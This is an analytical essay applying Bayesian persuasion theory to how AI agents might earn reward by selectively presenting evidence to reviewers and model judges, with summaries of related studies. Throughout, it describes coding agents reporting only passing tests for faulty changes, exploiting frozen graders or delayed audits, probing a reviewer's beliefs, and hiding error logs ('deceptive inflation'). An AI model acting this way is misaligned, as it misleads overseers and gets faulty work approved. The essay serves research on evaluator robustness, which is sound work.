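The upper bound doesn't cover a reviewer whose beliefs about the agent are out of date. Suppose an earlier version of the agent disclosed everything, and she learned from experience that a passing report meant a correct change. For each change, a new version looks for a test that the change passes, which is usually easy to find even for faulty code, and reports only that test. Her posterior that the change is correct is now always 1, so her posteriors average 1 instead of the prior of 0.4. This violates Bayes plausibility, so the upper bound no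 longer holds. The agent earns a reward of 1, twice the persuasion value, even if every report is true.

The agent can exceed the bound even if her beliefs are less wrong than this. She approves changes with passing reports as long as she believes that at most one in six faulty changes gets a passing report. If the actual share is f, the agent earns 0.4 + 0.6f. When f is one half, it earns 0.7, and only 57 percent of the changes she approves are correct, though she thinks at least 80 percent are.

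Kamenica and Lin also show that, leaving aside exceptional preferences, commitment raises the sender's reward exactly when his best rule has to randomize. The prosecutor, for example, gets no convictions from cheap talk, a 30 percent conviction rate from the best rule without randomization, and 60 percent from the best rule overall. If a rule without randomization is optimal, the sender likes the action it produces in each state at least as much as any other action it produces, so he has no reason to break it. A related sign that commitment matters is that the optimal rule leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions, as the coding agent's rule does at 0.8.

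With two verdicts and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. For the rest, the persuasion value overstates what a sender without commitment can get from a receiver who understands him. An analyst may still prefer to compute the persuasion value because it takes only a linear programme, while even approximating the best cheap-talk payoff is NP-hard in general, as Kamenica and Lin note.

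### A rule that the agent follows most of the time

Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender who announces an official reporting rule. The report follows the rule with some probability, which they call credibility. Otherwise the sender sees the true state and sends whatever message he likes. The receiver knows this probability, but she can't tell whether the report she received was produced by the rule or chosen by the sender.

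For the coding agent, write x for the probability that a report follows the rule. When the agent overrides the rule, it always shows passing evidence. The most reassuring rule it could announce is full disclosure, under which passing evidence for a faulty change can come only from an override. Out of all changes, 0.4 are then correct with passing evidence and 0.6(1 − x) are faulty with passing evidence. The reviewer approves if correct changes make up at least 80 percent of this group:

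0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − x)) ≥ 0.8

0.6(1 − x) ≤ 0.1

x ≥ 5/6

If the agent follows its official rule at least five times in six, it can still earn 0.5 by making the rule stricter to offset the overrides. At x = 0.9, for example, overrides give passing evidence to 10 percent of faulty changes, so the rule can give it to about 7 percent of the faulty changes it handles, and the total is again one in six. At x = 0.8, even under the strictest rule, a change with passing evidence is correct with probability only 0.77, so the reviewer rejects everything and approvals fall from 0.5 to 0.

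Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that whenever the sender benefits from commitment, a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. They also prove that collapses rarely occur just below full credibility, so an agent that breaks its rule once in a hundred cases usually loses nothing.

The cut-off depends on how strict the evaluator is. The agent can override its optimal rule with a probability no higher than the share of faulty work for which that rule shows passing evidence. It must follow the rule at least a third of the time if the evaluator's bar is 0.5, and about 93 percent of the time if the bar is 0.9. In the courtroom example, it must follow the rule at least four times in seven.

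The reviewer's average payoff is zero on both sides of the cut-off, so the collapse doesn't help her, but lower credibility can help other receivers. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a country's leader asks the central bank for a report to attract a firm's investment. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75 percent sure that it is bad, and 1 otherwise. With full credibility, the best report for the leader leaves the firm either 75 or 25 percent sure that the economy is good, and the firm profits no more than it would without the report. When credibility is two thirds, only a fully revealing official report can still persuade the firm to invest 2. The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3, while its average investment falls from 1.5 to about 1.33. The firm gains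 because the leader's original bad report withheld useful information. The reviewer can't gain this way, because the coding agent's failing evidence already proves a fault.

A penalty for deception can replace a binding rule. *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) defines deception as sending a message other than the one the receiver expects in that state, when this changes what she believes. The sender's penalty rises with the distance between the belief he causes and the belief the expected message would have caused. In the paper's example, the prior is one third and the bar is one half. The sender earns 0 if there is no penalty, one third if the penalty equals that distance, and two thirds if the penalty is unlimited.

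For the coding agent, let the penalty be c times the change in the reviewer's belief. Under full disclosure, passing off a faulty change as correct would earn the agent 1 and incur a penalty of c, so the reviewer can believe the agent only if c is at least 1. Below that, the agent earns nothing. At 1, it earns 0.4, and as c rises to 1.25, it can gradually move from full disclosure to its original rule, raising its reward to 0.5. A penalty for breaking a reporting rule makes honest communication possible, but a larger penalty also lets the agent gain more reward from a rule that is only selectively informative.

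### Whether training supplies commitment

The evaluator may be able to learn how a trained model chooses its evidence, because between updates the model's weights fix how likely each report is for each kind of code change. The model produces thousands of reports with the same weights, so a reviewer who later finds out which changes were faulty can learn how often faulty code comes with a passing report. The model can't make an exception in a single case where doing so would earn more reward unless its weights or input change. Kamenica and Lin mention that a sender might build a reputation for a degree of honesty because commitment is valuable, and a long record of reports could serve the same purpose here.

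The opposing argument is that training keeps changing the agent's weights toward whatever earned more reward from the reviewer at the time. Suppose the agent has reached its optimal rule. Showing passing evidence for one more faulty change then earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. A reviewer could in principle learn the agent's habits, but a frozen model doesn't, so its response to other passing reports stays the same and the agent loses nothing elsewhere. Later updates therefore keep favouring passing evidence for faulty work.

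The argument against commitment is much stronger for a frozen grader, because the persuasion value assumes that the evaluator interprets reports differently when the policy changes how it reports, and a frozen grader doesn't. The largest reward is then the highest score that any available report can get in each state, averaged using the true frequencies of the states. With a grader that takes any passing report as proof, this is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. With one that approves only complete integration results that show no failures, it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. How easy a frozen grader is to exploit therefore depends on how it interprets reports, and the persuasion value of 0.5 describes neither of these graders.

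Commitment is more plausible when something outside the policy determines what evidence the evaluator sees. If the software always runs the same tests and posts their full output, the agent can't override the result in a particular case, and the reviewer can know how often those tests miss a fault.

Models of learning in this literature often assume that the receiver knows how the sender chooses evidence. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who must discover, over many rounds, how well informed the receiver is. In every round, the sender publicly commits to a rule before the state is drawn, and the receiver updates correctly given that rule, so only the sender has anything to learn about the other party. In training with a fixed grader, the policy also adapts to the evaluator, but the evaluator is not told how the policy's reporting has changed.

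### A reviewer who finds out late

Many evaluators update their beliefs about how the evidence was chosen, but with a delay. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes a week. At the end of each week, the reviewer learns from an audit what share of that week's faulty changes came with passing evidence, and she assumes the share will be the same the following week.

If the agent keeps to one in six, it earns 0.5 every week and the reviewer's average payoff is zero. It could instead alternate between showing passing evidence for everything and reporting truthfully. In a week when the reviewer trusts it, it shows passing evidence for everything and earns 1. The audit exposes this, so she rejects everything the following week. The agent loses nothing by reporting truthfully that week, because it would earn nothing anyway. The next audit restores her trust, and the cycle repeats.

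The agent's average reward is again 0.5, but the reviewer does worse. In each trusting week she approves 600 faulty changes and her average payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2, while in each distrustful week it is zero. She averages −1 over the cycle, whereas she would get zero if she never read a report. The agent can therefore earn the same reward while doing very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the reviewer knows the current rule.

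With a stricter reviewer, alternating earns the agent more than any steady rule. If she loses 9 from a faulty approval, her bar is 0.9 and the persuasion value is about 0.44, but the cycle still earns 0.5. If her bar is only 0.5, the agent's steady rule does better, earning 0.8. A longer delay between the reports and the audit that covers them lengthens the cycle without changing the agent's average reward.

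*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about receivers in general. Under a certain condition, the sender's maximum payoff doesn't change much if the receiver's choices are only approximately optimal. But when the receiver is learning, the sender can sometimes earn much more than the classic persuasion value.

The cycle requires a policy to report truthfully in the distrustful week, when no report earns any reward. Training that responds only to the current week's rewards gives the policy no reason to do so. A policy that keeps showing passing evidence earns 1 a week until the first audit takes effect and 0 afterwards. Over a ten-week run, it averages 0.1 if the audit takes effect after one week and 0.6 if it takes six, so a slow enough audit lets even a short-sighted policy exceed the persuasion value.

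### A reviewer who starts from the wrong prior

An evaluator can know the presentation rule exactly and still be wrong about how often the work is good. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender and receiver who start from different priors and both update by Bayes' rule. An analyst can find a policy's actual expected reward by replacing the sender's prior with the true frequencies.

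With the linear reward, the agent gained nothing from selective presentation when the reviewer's prior was right, but it can gain when her prior is too high. The reward is her stated probability that a change is correct, and the true rate of correct changes is 0.4. If the agent reveals everything, she learns whether each change is correct, so the reward is 0.4 on average. If it reveals nothing, the reward equals her prior. With a prior of 0.6, the agent therefore gets 0.2 more by revealing nothing than by revealing everything. With a prior of 0.2, it does best by revealing everything.

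No rule for partial disclosure beats silence with the overconfident reviewer or full disclosure with the sceptical one. Let s be the posterior of an observer who sees the same evidence but starts from the correct 0.4. Alonso and Câmara show that the priors alone determine how one person's posterior maps onto the other's, whatever the evidence. The overconfident reviewer, who starts at 0.6, ends at 9s/(4 + 5s), and the sceptical one, who starts at 0.2, ends at 3s/(8 − 5s). The observer's posteriors do average to 0.4, so the analyst can plot the reward against s and take the concave closure as before. The curve is concave for the overconfident reviewer, so disclosing evidence can't raise the average reward, and convex for the sceptical one, so full disclosure raises it the most.

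With the pass-or-fail reward, a reviewer who is too optimistic approves too much faulty work, as in the earlier example of the confident tone. If she starts with a 0.6 probability that a change is correct, the agent earns 0.625 instead of 0.5. If she starts at 0.2, the agent can show passing evidence for only one faulty change in sixteen and earns at most about 0.44.

With three or more states, the policy can gain by showing some evidence even to an overconfident evaluator. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. If she shows him nothing, his effort is 1.7. If she discloses everything, she expects it to average only 1.1.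 She does best with a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's estimate rises to about 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. The politician gives this outcome a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three states and the sender's reward equals the receiver's estimate, the sender can make this kind of gain over silence for almost every pair of differing priors. To remove the policy's incentive to select evidence, a rater who scores work by its expected quality must therefore also know how often work of each quality occurs.

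## Measuring the gain with human raters and model judges

The coding agent's ceiling of 0.5 depends on a prior, a bar and the assumption that the reviewer reasons correctly. An analyst can use tasks with known answers to measure the prior and the bar on real evaluators and to test the assumption. The analyst can also use these tasks to measure how much reward optimised reports earn, which may be more or less than the ceiling.

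### Four reports on the same work

The experiment has five steps.

1. Take several hundred code changes and establish, with hidden tests or expert review, which of them are correct. Keep the changes fixed from then on, so that better work can't be mistaken for better presentation.
2. Prepare four versions of what a reviewer will see for each change: no report, the full record of tests and logs, a plain summary by someone with no stake in the verdict, and a report optimised for reward. The last can come from a trained policy, or from generating many reports and keeping the one that scores best.
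3. Assign the versions to reviewers at random, and never show a reviewer the same change twice. If some reviewers' scores helped to select the optimised reports, use different reviewers for the measurement.
4. Ask each reviewer how probable it is that the change is correct, before and after she reads, and record her verdict. The probability at which her verdicts switch is her bar.
5. Check the optimised reports for false statements, and analyse any that contain them separately. Otherwise the result mixes selection with lying.

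Step 4 needs care when the evaluator is a language model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of logically related future events. When each question had its own chat, almost every model broke almost every basic law of probability tested in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If the "before" and "after" beliefs come from separate chats, part of the difference between them may be noise. Asking both questions in one chat avoids this, but the judge may then stay close to its first answer. Asking some judges only the second question would show whether this happens.

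Suppose the experiment gives these results for 1,000 changes, of which 400 are correct. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns are shares of all changes.

| What the reviewer sees | Average belief afterwards | Approved | Faulty and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| Full record | 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| Plain summary | 0.41 | 42% | 3% |
| Optimised report | 0.525 | 60% | 20% |

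The optimised reports earn 0.20 more than the full record and 0.18 more than the plain summaries. The first difference is the measured gain over full disclosure. The second is the better estimate of what the optimisation added, because it excludes any gain from being short.

### Checking the evaluator's average belief

The optimised reports earn 0.6, which is more than the persuasion value of 0.5. The column of average beliefs shows that, after reading these reports, the reviewers put the probability of a correct change at 0.525 on average, although only 40 percent of the changes are correct. Rational reviewers who knew how the agent chose its evidence would average 0.4 whatever it showed them. At least part of the gain therefore comes from the reviewers' errors, and the persuasion value, which assumes rational reviewers, doesn't limit what the agent can earn from them.

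The right comparison is with the true success rate, not the reviewers' starting belief. If they had started at 0.3, a rise to 0.4 would have corrected a mistake.

The two columns are linked. If reviewers approve only at a belief of 0.8 or above, approving 60 percent of changes contributes at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to their average belief. Any approval rate above 50 percent puts that average above 0.4. So when a measured reward exceeds the persuasion value, either the reviewers' average belief is too high or they approve some changes at beliefs below 0.8.

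To find out how much of the gain comes from error, the analyst groups the changes by the reviewers' stated beliefs and counts how many in each group are correct.

| Stated belief | Changes | Correct | True share correct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 360 | 0.80 | Approve |
| 0.8 | 150 | 40 | 0.27 | Approve |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

Now replace each stated belief with the true share. The average returns to 0.4, because the true shares have to add up to the 400 correct changes. The beliefs remain spread out, at 0.8, 0.27 and 0, and reviewers who held them would approve only the first group, or 45 percent of changes. Full disclosure earns 40 percent. Of the gain of 0.20, then, 0.05 comes from spreading beliefs around the bar and 0.15 from beliefs that are too high. (The split is approximate, since a rational reader might learn more from the reports than these reviewers'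 stated beliefs reflect.)

The shift in average belief doesn't determine the gain. More than a third of the excess belief here is in the first group, which the reviewers would have approved anyway.

Reviewers can also pass the check on averages and still be badly wrong. Suppose they assign 500 changes a 0.8 probability of being correct and another 500 a probability of 0, but 300 of the first group and 100 of the second are correct. Their belief averages 0.4 and they approve 50 percent of the changes, which is the ceiling. But they approve 200 faulty changes, twice as many as under the agent's best rule against a rational reviewer, and their average payoff is −0.5 instead of zero. The check on averages shows whether the ceiling on reward applies, but measuring the harm requires the share of changes in each group that are actually correct.

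The check doesn't need a very large sample. With 400 changes and one independent judgement of each, if the reviewers are calibrated and always end up with a belief of either 0 or 0.8, the gap between average belief and the success rate has a standard error of about 0.014. A gap of 0.03 or more would then be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Gains that language models achieved against model judges

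Cheng and You measured persuasion between language models on 475 claims (375 according to an appendix), including some from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and from a set of persuasive arguments published by Anthropic. One model argued for each claim, and another, the judge, stated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). In practice, their persuasion gain is the rise in the judge's score from its initial position.

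With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points in one round of argument and 1.27 in three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. Four smaller or older open models gained at most 0.06 in one round and between 0.23 and 0.44 in three. Cheng and You divide the 1.27 by seven and report it as 18 percent of the scale, but a score can rise by at most six points, so 21 percent is more accurate. All of these models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, and the judges had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

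They also trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 claims, using the rise in the Llama judge's score as the reward. The table gives the small model's average gains in one round and in three, before and after training with the PPO algorithm. A second algorithm, GRPO, gave similar results.

| Judge | Small sender, untrained | Small sender, trained | DeepSeek-R1 |
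|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.23 / 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 / 1.34 | 1.45 / 1.67 | 1.48 / 1.81 |

Training the small model against one judge raised its gains against all three. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the model didn't merely learn to exploit that judge's quirks. It still fell far short of DeepSeek-R1 against the Llama judge in three rounds.

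In a single round, the choice of judge matters much more than the choice of sender. Mistral-7B moved 1.21 points towards the claim after an argument from an untrained 3B model. Replacing that model with DeepSeek-R1 added only 0.27 points. An analyst who had tested only DeepSeek-R1 against Mistral-7B would have seen a gain of 1.48 points and could have attributed it to the sender, when it came mostly from the judge's susceptibility. The untrained sender replaces the plain summary as the baseline here, and without it the analyst couldn't separate the sender's effect from the judge's.

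### Whether these gains are Bayesian persuasion

In the theory, the evidence depends on the state of the world. In the evaluation, the sender receives only a claim and an instruction to argue for it, although its prompt describes it as knowing the true state or having informative signals about that state. The sender would therefore argue for a false claim just as it would for a true one.

A rational judge who knew this would learn nothing from the fact that someone was arguing for the claim. It could still learn from the arguments, since true claims probably have better ones available, but then a weak argument should lower its support. If its starting beliefs were accurate and its score were proportional to its belief, the average score over many claims would not change, apart from rounding. Rounding to seven marks can add almost a point at most, when the judge starts just below the next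 mark. Rounding could therefore account for the gain of 0.23, but not for those of 1.27 and 1.48.

The larger gains therefore have some other source. The judge may have started out too sceptical and been right to change its mind. It may give marks out of proportion to its beliefs, like the generous rater described earlier. Or it may have been too easily convinced. The check on average belief can't show which explanation is right, because many of the claims have no known answer, such as the claim that society attaches an unreasonable stigma to physical violence compared with other kinds of harm.

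False evidence is another possible source of the gain. The judge is told in its prompt that the sender "uses the information objectively". In the published transcript on the violence claim, DeepSeek-R1 cites sentencing statistics, a university study and reforms in several countries, and the procedure has no step for checking them. The judge is also a frozen grader, so the gain can exceed the persuasion value.

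*Using Models to Persuade* may describe these exchanges better. In it, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study persuaders who propose a way of interpreting existing data. DeepSeek-R1 does something close to this in a transcript about seat belts. It argues that seat belt laws must be about revenue, because governments fine people for riding without a belt but allow smoking, which is deadlier. The judge could have known both facts already, and the sender adds a story that connects them.

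Cheng and You offer two pieces of evidence that the senders behave as the theory predicts. First, gains were generally larger when the judge's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high. This fits an evaluator with an acceptance threshold only while the prior is below the threshold, because above it the sender gains nothing over staying silent. Second, larger models' messages became less alike over the rounds, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure, but a sender can vary its messages without making them depend on what is true.

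They also collected 149 annotations of the judge's replies from 45 people. The annotators considered the direction of the judge's update reasonable in 77 percent of cases in the first round and 85 percent in the third, and rated its size at about 5 out of 7. Nobody tried to persuade the annotators. Their ratings show that the judge's replies looked plausible to people, but a plausible update can be too large, and detecting that would require claims with known answers.

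DeepSeek-R1's gain against the Llama judge rose more than fivefold from one round to three, a further sign that the judge may not be Bayesian. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, note that a sender facing a Bayesian receiver never gains by splitting information into stages, because a single well-chosen experiment does at least as well. Splitting does help against many kinds of non-Bayesian receiver. The rise isn't proof, because three rounds also gave the sender three times as many messages and let it answer the judge's questions.

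### Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have tested the theory on people in games where the experimenter knows the truth and the receiver knows the sender's rule. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports an experiment in which 384 New York University undergraduates played a game much like the courtroom example. A computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. Before the draw, the sender publicly chooses how often each colour of ball produces each message. The sender's best rule is to send "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The message "red" then raises the probability that the ball is red from 1/3 to 1/2, which is just enough for a rational receiver to guess red, so the receiver would guess red two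 thirds of the time.

The experimenters varied whether senders could misreport the ball's colour or only withhold it, and how likely the public rule was to bind them. When it did not bind them, senders could secretly revise the rule after seeing the ball. The experimenters measured how informative a sender's messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

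| Chance that the rule binds | Predicted, only withholding | Observed | Predicted, misreporting allowed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made senders less informative when they could only withhold and more informative when they could misreport. The changes were smaller than predicted, especially among senders who could only withhold, where informativeness fell from 0.90 to 0.77, about a quarter of the predicted drop. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to "commitment blindness". In the games where the rule bound senders 80 percent of the time, about three in ten strategies would suit a sender with no commitment.

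The receivers departed from Bayes' rule too. In a simplified version with two messages and full commitment, they guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence made red more likely than blue, and 11 percent of the time when it didn't. A Bayesian would have guessed red every time in the first case and never in the second. The receivers also responded to a message's label, separately from the evidence the message carried. When the evidence favoured red, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but only 38 percent if it was "blue". A report writer could presumably exploit the same habit by choosing a heading.

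Nearly nine in ten receivers were nevertheless consistent, behaving as if they had a personal threshold for evidence, which accounted for more than 80 percent of their guesses. Only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some of the others needed too much evidence and some too little. Fréchette and colleagues show that the average response is smooth because it combines individual responses that jump at different thresholds. Approval clicks from raters with different thresholds add up to a smooth reward curve in the same way.

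Because of this response, the persuasion value overestimates what a sender could earn from these students by selecting evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose people guess red 11 percent of the time at every posterior below one half and 57 percent of the time from one half upwards. The largest possible reward is then about 0.42 instead of 0.67, and the gain over full disclosure is about 0.15 instead of 0.33. The true gain was probably smaller still, because receivers guessed red more often as the evidence got stronger, which favours revealing more. The best reply to the actual receivers was more informative than the theoretical optimum, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Partial disclosure still beat full disclosure, and full disclosure beat saying nothing.

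Fréchette and colleagues also paid receivers less for correctly guessing red, which raised the probability of red needed to justify that guess from 1/2 to 3/4. Senders revealed more, as predicted, but the increase was about a third of the predicted size.

They summarise three other experiments with different designs. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov found that senders extracted more from receivers by choosing information than by offering money, and on average came close to the optimal strategy. Nguyen gave senders a short menu of rules, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved. Au and Li let senders pick the posteriors directly, so receivers didn't have to apply Bayes' rule, but behaviour still deviated from the standard theory.

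When evidence is verifiable but the sender has made no commitment, receivers typically err in the sender's favour. Fréchette and colleagues report that Jin and co-authors found receivers insufficiently sceptical of senders who show nothing, so senders hold back more than the unravelling argument implies. A reviewer with this habit would give some credit to a report that omits the integration tests.

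### A ceiling for evaluators who misread evidence

If an evaluator's errors are systematic, an analyst can build them into the calculation. De Clippel and Zhang (2022) show in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the concave closure still gives the sender's best payoff for a large class of faulty updating rules. Under these rules, the receiver's belief is a fixed function of her prior and the posterior that Bayes' rule would have given her. The analyst plots the reward against the correct posterior and takes the concave closure as before. This works because the correct posteriors still average to the prior, even if hers don't.

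Suppose the reviewer moves only three quarters of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. To bring her from 0.4 to 0.8, the evidence has to justify a posterior of about 0.93, so the agent's best reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.93, or about 0.43. If she moved only halfway, even proof would leave her at 0.7, and she would approve nothing.

Now suppose that she overreacts and moves her belief a quarter further than she should. Evidence that justifies a belief of 0.72 is then enough to win her approval, and the agent can earn 0.4/0.72, or about 0.56. She approves all the correct changes, plus faulty ones that make up about 16 percent of all changes, and her average payoff is about −0.22. She would do better to reject everything unread, which is never true of a rational reviewer. De Clippel and Zhang use the same method to study when persuasion harms the receiver.

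Unlike the original ceiling, the new one holds only for a single report. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* shows that the concave closure no longer gives the sender's best payoff once the sender can provide information in stages. That payoff is then usually hard to find, even in simple cases. Azrieli and Das consider receivers who underreact at first but reach the correct posterior if the sender keeps presenting evidence for it. A cautious reviewer of this kind may be safe from one report but not from a series, so an analyst should measure her over as many rounds as she will face in training.

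### Whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Results from 2026 depend heavily on whether the model can reason before it answers. Filbry and colleagues built a synthetic task in which a model must identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt includes the prior and the exact probability of each result for each protein, so there is a single correct posterior. Without reasoning, all five models they tested gave answers far from it after a few experiments. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it they came close to the correct posterior regardless of the number of results they had seen. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic errors.

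On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, so it made up the output and reported it as real. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. A judge's reasoning and tools can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) is less reassuring. It measured the correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs during a game and the changes Bayes' rule would require, and found that this correlation decays as play goes on. For beliefs read from inside the model, it fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple games, and by the third turn in a poker variant and a game of hidden identity. This is a further reason to measure a judge over several rounds.

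*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, and judged both models accurate. But in one of its studies, at least 95 percent of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning the model considered the evidence impossible under the alternative. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 1 from any prior above zero, so a model can match it without weighing the evidence against its prior.

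Even the protein task leaves out the hardest part of judging an interested party's report, which is estimating how likely each result is under each hypothesis. The task's prompt gives those probabilities. A reviewer who reads that the unit tests passed must estimate for herself how often the agent would have shown her a pass if the code were faulty. A judge could calculate perfectly from given probabilities and still get this estimate wrong.

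An analyst can separate the two abilities by presenting the same reports twice. In the earlier case, the agent shows passing evidence for every correct change and half of the faulty ones, and a change with passing evidence is correct with probability 0.57. In the first run, the prompt states the agent's rule for showing evidence, and a judge that answers 0.57 can do the calculation. The second run omits the rule. If the same judge now answers 0.8, it has wrongly assumed how the agent chose the evidence.

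## Whether trained models learn to present evidence selectively

The coding agent earns its highest reward, 0.5, by showing passing evidence for exactly one in six faulty changes. That fraction depends on the reviewer's prior and her approval threshold, but a model in training receives only a reward for each report. Whether it can find the right fraction by trial and error depends on how the reviewer responds to the agent's pattern of reporting.

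Against a frozen grader, the agent needs neither number. It only has to find reports that the grader approves and produce more of them.

A reviewer who responds to the agent's current rule is harder to exploit. As explained earlier, training that rewards reports one at a time keeps raising f, the share of faulty changes that come with passing evidence, even beyond the level that is best for the agent. Once f exceeds one sixth, this reviewer rejects every change. Every report then earns zero, so the rewards provide no signal for lowering f.

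A procedure that compared the average rewards of whole rules would do better. It would measure 0.46 at f = 0.1, 0.49 at f = 0.15 and zero at f = 0.2, so it could settle on a rule with close to the highest reward. Ordinary reward training is therefore better suited to exploiting an evaluator who doesn't adjust than to reaching the persuasion value against one who does.

### Finding an unknown belief by binary search

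Li and Lin (2025) prove in *Learning to Design Information* that a sender trying to learn an evaluator's belief can do so quickly. Their motivating example is a platform that charges a business user for every token a language model processes. The platform has an internal estimate of whether each request will succeed, and it wants the user to keep paying either way. It knows how often requests succeed but not the user's prior.

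The platform can infer that prior from the user's behavior. In the coding example, suppose the agent knows the reviewer's payoffs and the true success rate of 0.4, but not her prior, which is also 0.4. The agent can pick a possible prior, compute the value of f at which a reviewer with that prior would be just willing to approve, and announce that f. Her verdict on the next passing report then shows whether her actual prior is above or below the one the agent picked.

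| Announced f | Prior being tested | Her verdict after a pass | Range left for her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | Reject | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/12 | 0.25 | Approve | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/20 | 0.375 | Approve | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 7/36 | 0.4375 | Reject | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

Each verdict halves the range of possible priors. After four verdicts, the agent can assume the lowest remaining prior, 0.375, to be safe, and show passing evidence for three faulty changes in 20. It then earns a reward of 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5.

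A reviewer who understood this could reject reports she would otherwise approve, to seem more sceptical and get more informative reports later. Li and Lin's algorithm counters this by waiting a fixed number of rounds before it acts on an answer. They assume the reviewer cares less about later rounds than the current one, so with a long enough delay, she would lose more now from a false rejection than she could gain later, unless the immediate loss is tiny.

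They measure success by *regret*, which is the reward the sender would have earned over T rounds if it had known the belief, minus what it did earn. Their algorithm keeps total regret below a constant times log² T. A rough count explains the square: the search takes about log T questions, and the delay after each one also has to grow like log T. When T rises from a thousand to a million, log² T grows fourfold. By comparison, √T, the least regret they would expect from a sender that estimated the prior from the frequency of past states, grows about 32-fold. (That method would fail here anyway, because the receiver's belief may not match the true frequencies.)

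Not knowing the prior is therefore not much of an obstacle to a sender with the right algorithm. But Li and Lin designed this algorithm by hand, and their sender announces its rule before every round to a receiver who believes it, which a policy in training does not do. The theorem involves no trained model, so it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to search this way from reward alone.

### When raters see only part of the work

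*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's judgements. In its theoretical model, a rater compares two runs by an agent but sees only part of what happened in each, such as a log file. She forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good each run was, and picks the one she thinks is better. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore learns her estimate of a run's value instead of the true value, and favours the policy whose runs look best to her.

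The analysis tracks two kinds of mistake. A policy's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which the rater overrates its runs, counting zero for runs she doesn't overrate. Its *underestimation error* is the same for runs she underrates. Their difference is the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

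When work is either good or bad and the evaluator either passes or fails it, this is the earlier identity, in which the change in reward relative to full disclosure equals the rate of false approvals minus the rate of false rejections.

If the policy that is truly best and the policy that looks best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so it must have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

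In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics cards. A failed CUDA installation leaves an error in the log unless the agent has added a short piece of code that discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 2, skipping installation 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2, and installation works half the time. The rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure only 10 percent of the time, so she values such a log at −0.2.

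| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
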